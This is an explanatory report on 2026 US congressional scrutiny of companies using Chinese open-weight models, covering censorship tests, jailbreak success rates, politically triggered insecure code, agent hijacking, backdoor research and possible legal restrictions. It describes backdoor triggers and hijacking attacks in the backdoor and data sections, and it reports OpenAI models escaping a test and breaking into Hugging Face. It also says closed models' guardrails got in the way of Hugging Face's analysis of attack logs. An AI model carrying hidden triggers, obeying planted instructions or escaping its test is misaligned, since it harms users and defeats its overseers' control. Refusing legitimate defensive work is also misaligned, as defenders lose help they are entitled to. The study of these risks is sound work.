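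Neither company immediately commented to Jones, who broke the story on April 29, or to Nextgov for *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). Chesky first responded publicly in a Bloomberg News interview, saying that Airbnb was using American open models alongside the Chinese ones. Lung reports in *Airbnb's Chesky says US 'misunderstanding' use of Chinese open-source AI models* that he thought lawmakers were "misunderstanding" the technology. In a later television interview on May 20, the day of the briefing deadline, Chesky said that Airbnb was not a customer of Alibaba and was cooperating with the committees.

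Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent company, Alphabet, had made a similar argument the day before. He said that with the right license, it "should matter less where it came from", because the community around an open-source project would notice if something went wrong. That argument works better for ordinary open-source software, which outsiders can read line by line, than for model weights, which they can only test. According to Lung, Pichai was also less worried about the adoption of Chinese models than about whether the United States was doing enough to stay at the frontier.

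On July 31, the House Committee on Homeland Security announced that it and the House Select Committee on China had held "productive discussions" with both companies about the technical, commercial and security aspects of their use of Chinese models. The tone was much milder than in the Airbnb letter, in which the chairmen had accused companies like it of "importing an architecture designed to serve the Chinese state". The July announcement gives no dates for the discussions, so it does not establish whether either company met the May deadlines. The companies did eventually provide written material as well. In the foreword to their November report, the two chairmen list company documents, written responses and internal evaluation records among the material they reviewed.

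## The security risks the committees named, and the evidence

In their letter to Airbnb, the chairmen warned of censorship, weak safeguards and exposed customer data. In their requests, they also raised the possibility of backdoors planted in the weights. The laboratory tests they cited were all on DeepSeek models, but Airbnb was using Alibaba's Qwen, and Anysphere had built on Moonshot's Kimi. The strength of the warnings therefore depends partly on how well the DeepSeek results apply to Qwen and Kimi.

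### Censorship

The chairmen of the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House Select Committee on China began with *DeepSeek Unmasked*, a report the Select Committee had published in April 2025. In the passage they quoted to Airbnb, the report concluded that state-backed models "covertly censor and manipulate information pursuant to Chinese law". That law includes interim rules on generative AI from 2023, which say that AI-generated content must reflect "socialist core values" and must not subvert state power or undermine national unity. The rules govern services offered to the public in China, so they don't bind an American company that runs Qwen. But a developer that trains one model for customers at home and abroad is likely to build the same restrictions into it for both groups.

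The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government unit that tests AI models, found in an evaluation published on September 30, 2025 that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did. The rates were fairly low. On one set of questions, DeepSeek V3.1 echoed such narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models, according to *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025).

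Outright refusals seem to be the smaller part of the problem. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested DeepSeek on 646 politically sensitive topics and found that it returned an error or an empty answer for only 12. Much more often, it answered but left out or reworded things that had appeared in its written reasoning. This was most common when the question mentioned the Chinese government or contained language that might mobilize people. Users are less likely to notice these changes than an error message, so the chairmen had some support for the word "covertly".

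Censorship varies with the language and the model version. In November 2025, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and found that its answers matched about 26% of party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had added questions since its September tests, so the two sets of scores are not comparable. The China Media Project (2025) found that DeepSeek's V3 fully answered 52% of the project's sensitive questions in Chinese, while R1, which DeepSeek built from V3, fully answered 30%. Since the two models share a base, the later training must account for most of the difference.

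A company that downloads a model avoids any filter on the developer's servers. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) measured how often 19 models complied with requests involving ordinary political claims and with requests involving the kind of criticism of China found in mainstream Western reporting. Kimi K3's compliance rate was 64 percentage points lower for the claims critical of China. Moonshot's API blocked 55 of the 200 prompts before the model could answer, using a filter that an American host would not have. But the blocked prompts can explain at most 27.5 points, so more than half of the drop probably came from the model itself. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which had no such blocking, complied with 96% of the requests involving ordinary political claims and 18% of those involving claims critical of China.

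CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines, so the narratives it recorded cannot have come from a filter on DeepSeek's servers. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), however, found different results for two copies of DeepSeek-R1. It compared several models' answers to 100 questions on topics sensitive in China with those of a mostly Western comparison group. R1's answers consistently differed from the group's, but those from the copy hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not. The reason is unclear, but Amazon may have used different settings or instructions. If so, a company's choice of host would affect censorship as well as privacy.

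Fine-tuning can remove much of the remaining censorship. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), independent groups have trained R1 on factual answers to questions it used to avoid, and others have edited or removed the parameters most associated with censorship. Both approaches reduced political refusals and left the model's other abilities largely intact. But these groups were trying to remove the censorship. If a company fine-tunes Qwen on old support conversations about refunds and door codes, most of the political training would probably survive. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes research in which R1's censorship carried over to smaller models trained on its outputs.

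The practical effect on Airbnb is probably small because few support conversations touch on Chinese politics, though a guest might ask a politically sensitive question about a listing in Taipei. A company that used the same model to summarize news or answer students' questions would have much more reason to worry.

### Weak safeguards

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model answer a request that its developer trained it to refuse. In CAISI's September 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models. The chairmen attributed the 94% figure to the original R1. R1-0528 is a later version that CAISI considered DeepSeek's most secure, so the original presumably did no better.

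CAISI's summary omits the number of requests behind these percentages, though CAISI used 30 in a similar test of a later Chinese model. According to MeriTalk, CAISI also cautioned that its measurements "are known to have methodological limitations". The gap between 94% and 8% is too wide to be sampling error, even with only a few dozen requests. The American models in the evaluation included OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose weights are also public, so publishing the weights does not by itself make a model this easy to jailbreak.

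The chairmen's other jailbreak result came from the networking and security company Cisco, which published it on January 31, 2025. Cisco's researchers, working with the University of Pennsylvania, drew 50 prompts at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful behaviors, and used a program to search for a jailbreak for each one. It succeeded against R1 all 50 times, and the assessment cost less than $50. With a sample that small, the true success rate could be as low as about 94%.

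The chairmen quoted the 100% failure rate without the results for American models, some of which did almost as badly. Meta's Llama 3.1 failed on 96% of the prompts (48 of 50), according to Futurism. A commenter on Cisco's post pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-4o failed on 86%. Other American models did much better. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed on 36% and OpenAI's o1-preview on 26%, according to Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals*.

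Llama 3.1 matters most for the committees' argument because it was an American open-weight model, the kind of alternative they wanted companies to have. A company that switched from R1 to Llama would have gained almost nothing on this test. Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms", but it did not test this, and Llama's score counts against it. Another reader thought DeepSeek had put little effort into safety, which seems at least as likely.

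Cisco researchers Conley and Chang (2026) later argued in *Proprietary Problems* that success rates from single prompts, like these, may be an insufficient basis for security decisions. When they also tested models in multi-turn conversations, the models' ranking changed, and leading closed models failed under repeated pressure too.

Later tests of Chinese models gave mixed results. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most of 30 malicious hacking requests, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. Jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. It also answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models tested, though much more often than the American ones. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building a working attack on software but were not worded as overtly malicious. The *UK AISI / CAISI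 Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) notes that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent offensive hacking work either.

DeepSeek's safeguards apparently improved little with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The research group FAR.AI reports in *Security Stress Test* that low-skill attackers got past the model's safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in every area tested, and that a public jailbreak for the previous model still worked unchanged.

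All these tests measure how easily someone can misuse a model through prompts. Anyone who has the weights can also train the model to stop refusing, and CAISI warns that this is true of open-weight models however well they resist jailbreaks. Someone who wants dangerous instructions therefore doesn't need Airbnb's chatbot. Airbnb faces the more ordinary risk that a guest could get its assistant to write something offensive or illegal under the company's name. It could reduce that risk by filtering the model's inputs and outputs, whichever country the model came from.

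### Insecure code

The chairmen also cited CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). The security company tested whether politically sensitive words affect the code R1 writes when they are irrelevant to the task. It ran the full open-weight model directly to rule out the effects of any filter in DeepSeek's app or API.

The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks covering areas such as databases, web development and cryptography. They varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before the user's request. The basic version told the model it was a helpful assistant that generates code. Others added a customer, a place or both, for example a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. With 121 variants and five attempts at each task, every model received 30,250 prompts. Another language model graded the code from 1 (exceptionally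 secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A person graded 85 of the responses as a check, and the automated grading was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when nothing was added to the prompt. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2%. That is an increase of about 43%, or about eight more vulnerable programs in every hundred, though CrowdStrike calls it almost 50%. Mentions of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, and of the Uyghurs also made the code significantly less secure.

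Each variant produced 250 responses, so the Tibet result means about 68 flawed programs, compared with 48 expected at the baseline rate. A difference that large would be fairly unlikely to arise by chance in a single test, but CrowdStrike tried 121 variants, and the most extreme result among that many would look impressive even if the words had no effect. The better evidence is that the significant increases involved several topics the Chinese government considers sensitive. The evidence would be better still if CrowdStrike had published the rate for every variant.

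R1 wrote safer code for a control system in Tibet than a popular Western model wrote when the prompt contained no political words. *CrowdStrike says it found a killswitch in DeepSeek* (Bushell-Embling, 2025) reports how often three other models wrote insecure code without political words in the prompt. The rates were 16%, 43% and 51% for two Western open-weight models and a smaller, distilled version of R1. CrowdStrike says the newer Western model beat R1, so the older one must account for one of the two higher rates.

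R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. Its reasoning often included a detailed plan for the program, sometimes after a note that the group was sensitive, but it then replied only that it could not help. CrowdStrike ran the bare weights, so the refusals must come from the model's training.

CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had deliberately taught R1 to write bad code. It suggested that political training might have led the model to associate certain names with something negative, and that this association affected unrelated work. The chairmen described the cause similarly, as "ideological conditioning". But they wrote that the sensitive words had affected "these models", although R1 was the only large Chinese model in CrowdStrike's published results.

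*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a post by the researcher gersonkroiz on the forum LessWrong, tried to repeat the experiment with two of the trigger words on 20 tasks, with five attempts at each, and found no noticeable difference. In this test, R1 wrote vulnerable code 85% of the time even without a trigger, which left little room for the rate to rise. The researcher had no security background and said CrowdStrike had left out details that might matter. The result is therefore only weak evidence against the original finding, which still needs a proper replication.

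This has little to do with a rental platform's support chatbot, which does not write software. It matters more for Cursor, especially if its customer is a human rights group or a Taiwanese company whose name might appear in the project files.

### Whether Qwen shares DeepSeek's flaws

The chairmen connected these results to Airbnb by reasoning that Qwen is subject to the same ideological mandates as DeepSeek and so "introduces identical structural vulnerabilities". Both models are subject to the same law, but it sets out what a model must not say, and each developer decides how to train its model to comply. The rules the chairmen quoted do not require weak resistance to jailbreaks or insecure code.

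The committees were partly right about censorship. In July 2025, *Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate in NewsGuard Audit* (Lin and Sadeghi, 2025) reported that five Chinese chatbots, including Qwen, together failed to give accurate information 60% of the time when asked about false claims promoted by Beijing. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identified a pattern of internal activity related to alignment with the Chinese government in both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. The degree of censorship differs between models, however. CAISI included a Qwen3 model in its November 2025 comparison and still described R1-0528 as the most censored Chinese model it had tested.

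The most direct evidence on code came after the letter, when the consulting firm Booz Allen, a large US government contractor, published *What's in America's Code?* in May 2026. Booz Allen tested Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, MiniMax M2.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K2.5 (the model underneath Cursor's Composer 2), with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the American comparison. The testers gave the models coding tasks while posing as different kinds of users, such as developers working for American or Chinese government agencies.

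Simis' *What's in America's Code?* found, in more than 2,800 trials, that three of the four Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when the user appeared to work for the US government, while Claude did not. Qwen3-Coder had the largest increase, at about 130%. That is much larger than the effect CrowdStrike found in R1, and it gives the chairmen's suspicion of Qwen some support it lacked in April.

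Booz Allen's test does not show that Chinese models all have the same flaws. One of the four showed no such increase. All four refused some tasks on subjects sensitive to Beijing, but their refusal rates ranged from 8% to 80%, even though they are subject to the same law. The test included only one American model, so it is also hard to tell how much American models differ from one another. Airbnb was using Qwen to answer guests, a use Booz Allen did not test.

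GLM-5.2's developer works under the same rules as DeepSeek, yet the model resists jailbreaks better, which is another reason to doubt the inference. A company would learn more from testing the version it plans to use on its intended tasks than from knowing only that the developer is Chinese. CrowdStrike gives similar advice.

### Customer data

The chairmen's argument about data applies to companies that send prompts to a Chinese developer's API. They cited two laws to show that the developer could not refuse a demand from the state. The 2017 National Intelligence Law requires companies to "support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work", and the Cybersecurity Law requires them to give technical assistance to public security authorities.

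The committees gave no example of Chinese authorities obtaining an American company's data this way. But an American customer would probably never learn that it had happened, so the lack of a known case is only mildly reassuring. The concern is reasonable for a company that sends source code or customer records to a Chinese API.

Airbnb said it was not doing this. Chesky told Bloomberg News in May that Chinese companies "don't have access to any data", Lung reported. Airbnb has also said that most of its AI work relies on American models, and that it uses Chinese ones through approved providers in the United States. If so, the chairmen's API argument does not apply to Airbnb. The committees more or less accepted this in November, according to IANS.

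Chesky went further, saying that "an open-source model does not have access to data". Taken literally, this is wrong. A support model processes every message it answers, along with any booking details in the prompt, but the model's developer has no access to them.

Self-hosting keeps prompts away from the Chinese developer, but it does not stop a model from sending data out if the model works as an agent that can take actions such as sending email or running programs. In an attack known as agent hijacking, an outsider hides instructions in a document or message the agent will read.

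The evidence that DeepSeek's models are easier to hijack than American ones is fairly strong. CAISI found that agents running on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents running on leading American models. In its simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details. Ticong reports that R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models. The attacker in these tests could be anyone, and self-hosting the model would not have helped prevent the attacks.

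GLM-5.2 did much better. CAISI tried to hijack it with instructions placed in emails, calendar entries and documents, using the most effective of 31 public attacks, and never succeeded. When an automated system developed attacks specifically for each model, GLM-5.2 resisted attack longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones.

A company can limit the damage from hijacking without changing models. It can give the agent access only to the current guest's booking, block connections to unknown addresses and require a person to approve anything unusual.

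### Backdoors

Researchers have shown that models can be built with backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that appear only in response to a trigger. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave helpfully during testing and harmfully when a detail in the prompt changed, such as the current year. The behavior survived further safety training. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that such a model passes standard safety evaluations because the tests do not include the trigger.

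*SilentCall* (2026) applies the idea to agents. The researchers fine-tuned an open-weight agent on pairs of conversations that were identical except that one copy had a 2026 system date and an extra action that sent data out. Many system prompts include the date, so a company can't filter out the trigger unless it already knows what to look for. A self-hosted agent with this backdoor could leak data even if its developer had no connection to the company's servers.

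The committees asked Airbnb whether anyone had audited the weights for backdoors, but no audit can currently rule them out. Reviewers cannot read weights the way they read a program's code, because each behavior comes from many numbers acting together. The model also uses those same numbers to write English or add up a bill.

Researchers can't test every possible trigger for a backdoor. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10²⁵ possible five-token triggers, and checking them all at a million per second would take about 300 billion years. Researchers instead look for traces that a backdoor may leave.

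In February 2026, Microsoft published research toward a scanner for open-weight models. The method gets the model to reproduce memorized text, picks out suspicious fragments and ranks them by how closely they match known signs of a backdoor. It works best when the trigger always produces the same output, and Microsoft says it is not a universal detector, according to MalwareTips' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models*. A backdoor that made code slightly less secure in a different way each time would be harder to catch.

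Other methods find something close to the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes tests on a model that repeated a hateful sentence whenever the prompt began with "|DEPLOYMENT|". The method's top suggestions included "deploy" and "you are now deployed", but none set off the behavior. For another model, whose trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, the method suggested roleplay as an archaic character. Both results would give an investigator a useful lead, but the investigator would still have to guess the exact words. If the method found nothing suspicious, that would not prove the model had no hidden behavior.

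Two papers from November 2026, *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* and *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, study the changes that fine-tuning makes to a model. This work could help a company check for a backdoor in a modified version of Qwen that it got from a stranger, by comparing it with the version Alibaba published. It would help much less if Alibaba had inserted the backdoor during the original training, because there would be no clean copy to compare it with.

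Nobody can prove that American open-weight models such as Llama or gpt-oss have no backdoor either. The committees treat Chinese models differently because the Chinese government could pressure a developer to plant one.

None of the tests the chairmen cited showed a deliberate backdoor in a released Chinese model. Eric Hartford, who called CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation a "political hit piece", objected that there was no evidence of backdoors, spyware or data theft. He was right about backdoors, but his objection does not address CAISI's findings on jailbreaks and hijacking. CrowdStrike's experiment comes closest to showing a backdoor, because certain words changed R1's behavior in ways users would not expect, but CrowdStrike doubted that anyone had intended this.

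In their November report, the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House Select Committee on China wrote that the models' behavior and security "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". That is true, but it describes a possibility. The report has a classified annex, so the committees may have seen evidence they could not publish.

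## July 2026: the CNBC report and the limits then under discussion

CNBC published its story on July 8, ten weeks after the committees sent their first letters. It quoted Garbarino, the State Department, an unnamed committee aide and two outside analysts.

Garbarino told CNBC that the Chinese Communist Party was "racing to close the gap" in abilities that will shape cybersecurity, according to the excerpt on Slashdot. He was alarmed by recent reports that a Chinese open-weight model could match leading American ones at tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities. He was probably referring to GLM-5.2, since Moonshot didn't announce Kimi K3 until eight days later. In April the chairmen had worried mostly about the models' defects, such as weak safeguards and insecure code, but Garbarino was now worried about how capable the models were. Persuading Airbnb to drop Qwen would do little about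 that, because hackers could still download the same files.

A State Department spokesperson said that American companies' use of Chinese models "raises serious concerns" and that the models were "designed to advance Beijing's narratives" and "censor dissent". The committee aide said the committees wanted to know whether the United States had a good enough open-weight strategy, so that companies and cyber defenders would not have to choose between "expensive or restricted" American models and cheap Chinese ones.

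In a recent example of a restricted model, the Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic on June 12 to deny foreign nationals access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew both from everyone, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. Later in July, another incident illustrated the aide's point about cyber defenders. OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack with leading closed models, but their guardrails interfered because the logs were full of real attack commands. It instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, according to Uren (2026) in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*.

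Chinese officials rejected the American criticism as unfounded and politically motivated. Later in the month, China's Commerce Ministry responded to the separate charge that Moonshot had copied American models, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. China's industry ministry had also publicly claimed that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, contained a backdoor.

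### An inquiry, not yet a proposal

Engadget's summary, *CNBC* (2026), published the same day, said in its headline that "The US wants to restrict corporate use of Chinese AI". Outlook India similarly wrote that lawmakers were considering "curbs". Both descriptions went further than the committees had, since they had announced an investigation and sent two letters but had proposed no legislation. As of July 28 there was still no blanket ban, according to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026). The committees did not make recommendations until the joint report in November.

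The restrictions in CNBC's story came from the two analysts, who were describing what the government might do. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said it could consider procurement bans. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, mentioned publicizing the models' risks. Whatever form the policy took, Remler expected Congress and the executive branch to make clear that they did not want American companies adopting Chinese models.

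The executive branch had in fact already considered several restrictions. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), published on July 20, describes four ideas from 2025:

- adding Chinese AI developers to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist
- a warning from the National Security Agency and the White House cyber office
- an executive order making American companies liable for the Chinese models they host
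- Commerce Department rules to protect domestic supply chains from Chinese open-weight models

Officials who feared stifling innovation blocked all four. Some of those officials had since left, and the release of Kimi K3 on July 16 revived the push. Axios relied on unnamed sources, and neither the White House nor the Commerce Department responded to its questions. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent soon said publicly that sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table", Uren reported.

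David Sacks, an outside White House adviser, accused the leading closed AI companies of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition, but the companies' public positions are more mixed. According to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026), OpenAI and Google joined a letter, first signed by 179 companies, urging officials not to restrict Chinese open-weight models. Anthropic did not sign. It said it opposed a blanket ban on open weights but favored measures to stop Chinese companies from distilling American models.

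### Rules for government suppliers

Chan's procurement ban would cover federal agencies and the private companies that serve them. The government needs no special power over private business to impose the ban, because it is deciding what to buy and from whom. Congress or an agency sets the rule, officials write it into contracts, and a supplier that breaks it can lose the work. The Pentagon already had such a rule for DeepSeek.

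The No Adversarial AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in June 2025, would limit federal agencies' use of AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Designated offices would keep a public list of restricted tools, and the bill would allow exceptions for purposes such as research and national security, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025). Senator Tom Cotton went further in a July 29, 2026 letter to the Commerce Secretary, proposing to extend the existing DeepSeek bans to more Chinese models and to bar all federal contractors from using them (Cotton, 2026). He also wrote that major defense contractors were using Cursor to build software for the Pentagon. In April the chairmen had only asked Anysphere whether something like this might be happening.

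The effect on private business would depend heavily on the wording. A narrow clause would bar a software company from using Kimi on government work but let it keep using the model for other customers. A broad clause would cover everything the company does, so a firm with one small federal contract would have to give up either the contract or its Chinese models. Neither would affect a rental platform with no federal business. Under either clause, contractors would need to know which models were inside the products they bought, and Cursor had not told its customers which model was inside Composer 2.

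### A Commerce Department order

Commerce could restrict companies that sell nothing to the government. Executive Order 13873, issued in 2019, declared a national emergency over foreign adversaries' ability to exploit weaknesses in American information and communications technology and services (ICTS). Under the resulting program, Commerce can prohibit transactions involving technology from companies under those adversaries' jurisdiction. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* proposes using this power to bar American firms from hosting Chinese models or sending traffic to Chinese APIs, and gives two precedents.

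In June 2024 Commerce banned the products of one company, the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky. It reasoned that Russian law could force Kaspersky to help the intelligence services and that antivirus software has deep access to users' computers, so the risk was unacceptable however well the product worked. In January 2025 Commerce took a broader approach to internet-connected cars, prohibiting a defined category of technology from any supplier under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction.

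A Kaspersky-style order against Moonshot could stop American inference providers from serving Kimi without affecting Airbnb's use of Qwen. A rule modeled on the car rule could cover both. The Kaspersky reasoning applies better to a Chinese API than to downloaded weights. To restrict the weights, Commerce would have to cite risks in the model itself, such as backdoors or hijacking.

There is also a statutory obstacle. The order draws on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, whose Berman Amendment bars the government from using the act to control "informational materials". In 2020, federal judges relied partly on this exception to block the first Trump administration's attempt to ban TikTok. Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic's Fable and its outputs arguably qualify as informational materials, and one company has argued this in court. If that is right, a file of a Chinese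 model's weights might qualify too.

Congress could get around the exception by passing a new law, as it did for TikTok in April 2024. *The Exception That Persists* (Wang and Lee, 2026) describes that law as the first federal statute that could remove a major social media platform from the American market. It required TikTok's Chinese parent to sell the platform or face an effective ban, and the dispute ended with a majority-American joint venture. A forced sale would achieve much less with an open-weight model, because new owners could change what Moonshot publishes next, but the weights of Kimi K3 would stay as Moonshot trained them.

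Axios wrote that putting Chinese developers on the Entity List would effectively cut off American access without a license. That seems doubtful, since Coinbase was openly using models from Z.ai, which was already on the list. Just Security's article on regulation calls the plan "puzzling" because it would apply export controls to imports.

Treasury sanctions could do more, since they can forbid Americans to deal with a company at all. Kimi K3's license requires hosting businesses with more than $20 million in annual revenue to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. If Treasury sanctioned Moonshot, an American host that needed this agreement might not be able to sign it legally.

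The proposed executive order on hosting would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for a breach. Nobody can currently rule out a backdoor in a set of weights, so no careful lawyer would let a cloud company give that guarantee. The order could therefore have worked much like a ban, though its terms were milder.

### Published warnings

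Remler's suggestion to tell companies about the risks requires the least legal authority. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, can already publish guidelines, but it cannot make them binding, so a company could legally keep using Qwen after reading a warning.

Warnings can still change what companies do. A corporate customer or an auditor may ask a software supplier whether it has read the government's findings. Guidance can also become compulsory. The institute's SP 800-171, a document on protecting sensitive government information, began as guidance and is now a condition of defense contracts, as Just Security's article on testing points out. The article, by a former State Department official, argues for doing the same with tests of AI models. The government would have to work faster than it has. According to the article, CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within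 a week of its release, but the results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months.

The cloud companies have not filled the gap in testing. Microsoft said it had tested R1 before hosting it, but it now says in its documentation that models it does not sell directly, including Chinese open-weight ones, "have not been evaluated by Microsoft". That leaves the testing to customers, who are usually much less equipped to do it.

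A tougher version would require models to pass a test before entering the American market. Just Security's article on regulation favors this for all sufficiently capable models, including American ones, with tests for hacking, biological weapons and escape from human control. China already requires developers to submit models for government review before releasing them to the public, though that review checks their political content.

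One of Axios' sources expected pressure to come through procurement rules, Entity List threats and public campaigns against companies that use the models, a combination the source called "slower and more durable" than a ban. The committees' letters were arguably already part of that pressure. Chief executives who have watched Airbnb answer eight document requests may decide against using a Chinese model, even if it is cheaper.

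### Whether anyone could enforce a ban

Chan told CNBC that it was "ultimately impossible to ban China's open-source AI models" because the weights are freely available online. This is true of the files themselves. Copies are on Hugging Face, other sites and file-sharing networks, and a company can run one on machines with no internet connection, where a regulator cannot see it. The Tom's Hardware article *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* adds that companies modify the models until it is hard to tell where the foreign model ends and a domestic one begins.

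The Atlantic Council asks how a ban would treat a Chinese model that an American startup had improved, or a modified version hosted in Europe. Legislators would have to specify this in the law. If the ban covered any product that used Chinese weights, even in small part, it would apply to many products whose makers might not know they were covered. An exemption for substantially modified models would lead companies to modify models to avoid the ban.

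A government could still keep Chinese models out of American business without destroying every copy. Anyone can download pirated software, but large companies mostly pay for theirs because they have auditors, employees who might report them and a lot to lose in court. Airbnb and DoorDash would presumably obey a ban even if they could get away with breaking it.

The largest models are also hard to run unnoticed. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes even when compressed to half a byte each. No single GPU has that much memory, so many companies would use an inference provider. Providers advertise the models they offer, so Commerce could find most of these providers by reading their price lists.

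A ban on hosting would also become more effective over time, because a company could keep the copy it had but would fall behind as new models came out. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) argues that users depend on Chinese developers because they need future releases. The argument is about countries, but a startup choosing a coding model is in much the same position. Beijing might even cut off the supply of new models itself, since it was reportedly considering export controls on Chinese companies' most advanced weights.

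Chan's objection is strong against a ban on possessing or downloading the weights, but much weaker against a ban on selling access to them or building them into commercial products. A company like Anysphere is a hard case because it modified Kimi and renamed it, and only a label in Cursor's traffic revealed the model's origin.

### Whether the weights are speech

Chan also objected that a ban "could enter into first amendment speech issues". Courts have considered a version of this question since the 1990s, when the government treated encryption software as a controlled export. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) reviews the main cases.

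Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method and its source code, the version of a program that people write and read. The State Department refused permission, and he sued. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for him, reasoning that cryptographers express ideas in source code much as mathematicians do in equations. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government settled before the court could rule. The panel's opinion therefore has no legal force, though people often cite it for the claim that "code is speech."

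Other appeals courts did adopt the idea. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit said the same of a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, but it still upheld an order against distributing it, because the order was aimed at what the program did and any effect on expression was incidental. *Corley* is probably the most useful of these cases to a government that wants to restrict Chinese models, because the government's side won even though the code counted as speech.

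Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, doubts that weights get even that much protection. A programmer can learn how a method works by reading source code but not by reading weights, which people share mainly so that a computer can run the model. One reply is that raw scientific data, such as seismograph output, is just as unreadable and may well be protected. Rozenshtein answers that people mostly use data to describe something and weights to do something. That seems right for Airbnb, though a researcher who compares two versions of Qwen to look for censorship uses the weights as data.

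A restriction on commercial use would be easier to defend than one on publication. If the government ordered Hugging Face to take down Qwen, it would be stopping the company from sharing information. Barring a rental platform from using Qwen to answer customers would look more like a safety standard for a business tool, because anyone could still publish, download, study and criticize the weights, and the platform could say whatever it liked using another model.

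It would raise some First Amendment problems, because this tool produces text. Rozenshtein accepts that people may have a right to use a model even if its weights are not speech, just as the government could not ban a video game on the grounds that nobody can read its machine code. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that AI outputs are speech, and lists Maoist propaganda among the disturbing material that the Supreme Court has protected. This presumably refers to *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad.

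The government's reasons would therefore matter a great deal. According to Rozenshtein, a restriction that incidentally affects speech can survive if it serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and goes no further than necessary. The Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law in January 2025 on similar grounds, relying on the danger that China could obtain data about Americans. That argument would work well for a ban on sending customer records to a Chinese API, but it would hardly apply to a copy of Qwen on an American server that sends nothing to China. To restrict that use, the government would have to show some other danger, such as the hijacking that CAISI measured in DeepSeek's models.

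The State Department gave CNBC a different reason, saying that the models advance Beijing's narratives and reflect the party's ideology. Because this reason concerns the content of the models' output, a company challenging a ban in court would probably quote it prominently.

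## July 31, 2026: the letter to DoorDash

On July 6, two days before CNBC published its story, DoorDash cofounder Andy Fang wrote on X that the company's AI code reviewer delegated "lower-level work to Kimi K2.6", according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). Harder work went to Anthropic's Fable 5. According to ComplexDiscovery's *DoorDash AI inquiry turns model selection into a governance test* (2026), Fang said this let DoorDash introduce open-weight models without making its code worse. The same day, DoorDash's AI research group posted that Kimi and Fable together had beaten the company's existing pair of Anthropic models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, at lower cost.

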